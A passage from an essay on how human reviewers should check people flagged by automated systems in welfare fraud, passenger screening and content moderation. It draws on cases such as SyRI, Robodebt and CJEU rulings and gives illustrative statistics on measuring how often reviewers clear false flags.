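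The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar process for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments must explain to the city council how they plan to use a new technology, and the council decides after a public meeting.

This would have exposed some of the worst systems. An agency that had tested its caseworkers on files with known answers would almost certainly have noticed that they were upholding most false flags. But approval by elected politicians is a weak protection for unpopular groups. The Dutch parliament passed the SyRI legislation without debate, after the government had largely ignored criticism from the privacy regulator and its own legal advisers. Green could fairly reply that parliament had no evidence to consider, because the government refused to tell it how the system worked. Even with evidence,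 though, voters who never claim benefits may approve a system that mostly burdens people who do.

Laboratory tests may also overstate how careful reviewers are, because a reviewer who knows that researchers are watching may take more care than one with 60 files to finish by Friday. The monitoring that Green wants once the software is in use is therefore at least as important as the tests beforehand.

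Approving a system in advance cannot replace reviewing individual cases, and Green does not suggest that it should. A council that approved software for finding abuse images could not foresee that a particular father would photograph his son's infection for a doctor. Without individual review, the passenger-data units would have forwarded everyone who was flagged instead of one in six. Reviewers also find mistakes that an institution can use to improve its filter, which is why the CJEU requires the passenger-data units to update their criteria based on experience.

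Green argues that better reviewers could make an unjust system harder to oppose. That may be true, but it would be cruel to leave wrongly flagged people with poor reviewers just to strengthen the case for abolishing the system. It makes more sense to decide whether the filter should exist before deciding how to review its flags.

### Conditions for clearing an innocent person

A reviewer needs facts that the filter did not use, which the child-protection workers had and many of Michigan's investigators did not. Those facts must also be able to help the person flagged. The CJEU requires the criteria for screening airline passengers to cover "exonerating" as well as "incriminating" circumstances. Reviewers could follow the same principle by writing down what would clear the person before they look for anything else, and by starting with the least intrusive source.

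Reviewers also need to know the reason for the flag, in a form they can check. A reviewer can verify a reason such as "The declared wages differ from the March payslip", but a persuasive account of why the software is right may do harm. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments with a computer's help. Their choices became less accurate when the computer gave wrong advice with a simple explanation. A sensible compromise is to let reviewers record a first opinion before they see the software's conclusion, if the case is not urgent.

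The time reviewers need depends on the question. It takes a few seconds to see that a photograph shows a person driving, and longer to decide whether the driver is breaking the law. Even reviewers who are given enough time may rush if their organisation rewards speed. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and sent them demands for money. Staff were supposed to check the demands, but many processed them without a proper review because managers had set targets for how many to issue.

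Reviewers must be able to clear people without getting into trouble. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had the formal power to change the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. Heavy workloads and poor training also made changing the category harder. Requiring a written reason only when a reviewer overrules the software likewise discourages overruling, since agreeing is less work. An organisation that wants written reasons should also require them for upholding a flag.

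An organisation should wait until the review is over before acting against the person flagged. In the worked example, the agency flagged 2,780 people, of whom 1,980 were innocent. If each received 1,000 euros a month and reviews took a month, stopping payments during the review would withhold 1.98 million euros from innocent people. It would protect 800,000 euros that might otherwise go to rule-breakers, and the agency could reclaim some of that later. Waiting is riskier when a child may be in danger or a suspect may have a gun. Even then, an organisation can choose a measure that is easy to reverse and that lapses after a set deadline unless a reviewer has upheld it.

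An innocent person also needs to know about the accusation and have a chance to answer it before the decision. Often only that person has the fact that would clear them, as Michigan's agency found when it reached some of the claimants it had accused. Warning a suspected terrorist would be unwise, but the secrecy doesn't have to be permanent. In the passenger-data case, the court required authorities to make sure that people can understand enough about how the criteria work to decide whether to go to court. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, says this appears to create a duty to notify them.

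It is harder to decide whether to tell people whom reviewers clear from the file alone. A letter about a dismissed flag might frighten them more than the flag harmed them. The reasons for telling someone are much stronger once staff have read their private messages or spoken to a neighbour.

Finally, the organisation should delete the flag once a reviewer has cleared it. The passenger-data ruling prevents countries from keeping every passenger's details for five years regardless of risk, according to *CJEU Case C-817/19*, a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA). The limit is now six months in ordinary cases. If the screening revealed nothing, authorities may re-examine the passenger's data only on the basis of new circumstances. OpenAI's reassessment of old conversations would probably fail a similar test, because the company's criteria had changed, not the facts.

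Deletion alone could leave an innocent person worse off if the filter runs every year. A student who lives near her parents will set it off again for the same reason. If each year's review is independent and has a 20 percent chance of upholding a false flag, she has a 67 percent chance of at least one wrong decision in five years. The organisation should keep a short note that stops the same facts from flagging her again, and hide it from anyone who might take it as a sign of guilt.

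### What institutions should publish

The most useful figure is the share of *false* flags that reviewers clear. Institutions are more likely to know the share of *all* flags that reviewers clear, which can be very misleading. For example, two agencies might each flag 1,000 people and never clear a rule-breaker by mistake.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| False flags | 900 | 100 |
| False flags cleared | 720 | 95 |
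| Share of all flags cleared | 72% | 9.5% |
| Share of false flags cleared | 80% | 95% |

An innocent person who has been flagged would be better off at Agency B, even though Agency A seems much more willing to clear people. Agency A also puts nine times as many innocent people through a review, so an institution should publish the number of false flags as well.

It can estimate these figures by having independent auditors re-examine a random sample of its decisions, using new evidence and without seeing what the reviewers concluded. In the earlier example, reviewers upheld 1,116 flags and correctly cleared 1,584. If auditors re-examined 200 of the upheld cases and found 71 were wrong, about 396 of the 1,116 would be false. Reviewers would then have cleared about 80 percent of the false flags, with a margin of error of roughly three percentage points. The auditors would also have to sample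 the cleared cases to estimate how many rule-breakers the reviewers had let go.

An agency could check its reviewers more quickly by adding test files about invented innocent people to their work. Airport security managers similarly insert pictures of fictional weapons into the X-ray images that screeners examine, which keeps the screeners alert and measures how many threats they miss. The test files would have to resemble real false flags, or the results would make reviewers look better than they are.

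An institution should also publish how long it took to clear people and what it did to them first. Its report on the 1,584 innocent people it cleared might look like this, with invented figures:

| When reviewers cleared the person | People | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| After reading the file, without contacting anyone | 1,000 | 2 days |
| After asking the person for documents | 400 | 3 weeks |
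| After a home visit or questions to other people | 150 | 2 months |
| After stopping a payment | 34 | 7 months |

Another agency could clear the same 80 percent of false flags but visit 1,400 homes to do it. Without the breakdown, the two agencies would look equally good. The reported times should also account for unfinished cases. If staff clear 60 of 100 people within two days and leave the other 40 waiting for six months, the median for the finished cases is two days at most.

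These figures need to be broken down by group, since an average can hide a group that reviewers rarely clear. Institutions that lack such data could use grouped figures from a national statistics office, as the auditors of DUO's checks did. That way, no one's ethnic origin has to be added to a caseworker's file.

Some organisations, such as AI companies that refer users to the police, can't always establish which flags were false. They can still report how many conversations their staff read, how many they dismissed, how long the review took and what the police found.

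Institutions should also report how many correct flags reviewers wrongly cleared, because publishing only the share of false flags cleared could tempt managers to clear everybody. Governments often argue that openness would help people evade detection, as the Dutch government did over SyRI. That can justify keeping a particular rule secret for a time, but publishing the number of innocent people staff visited at home would not help anyone cheat.
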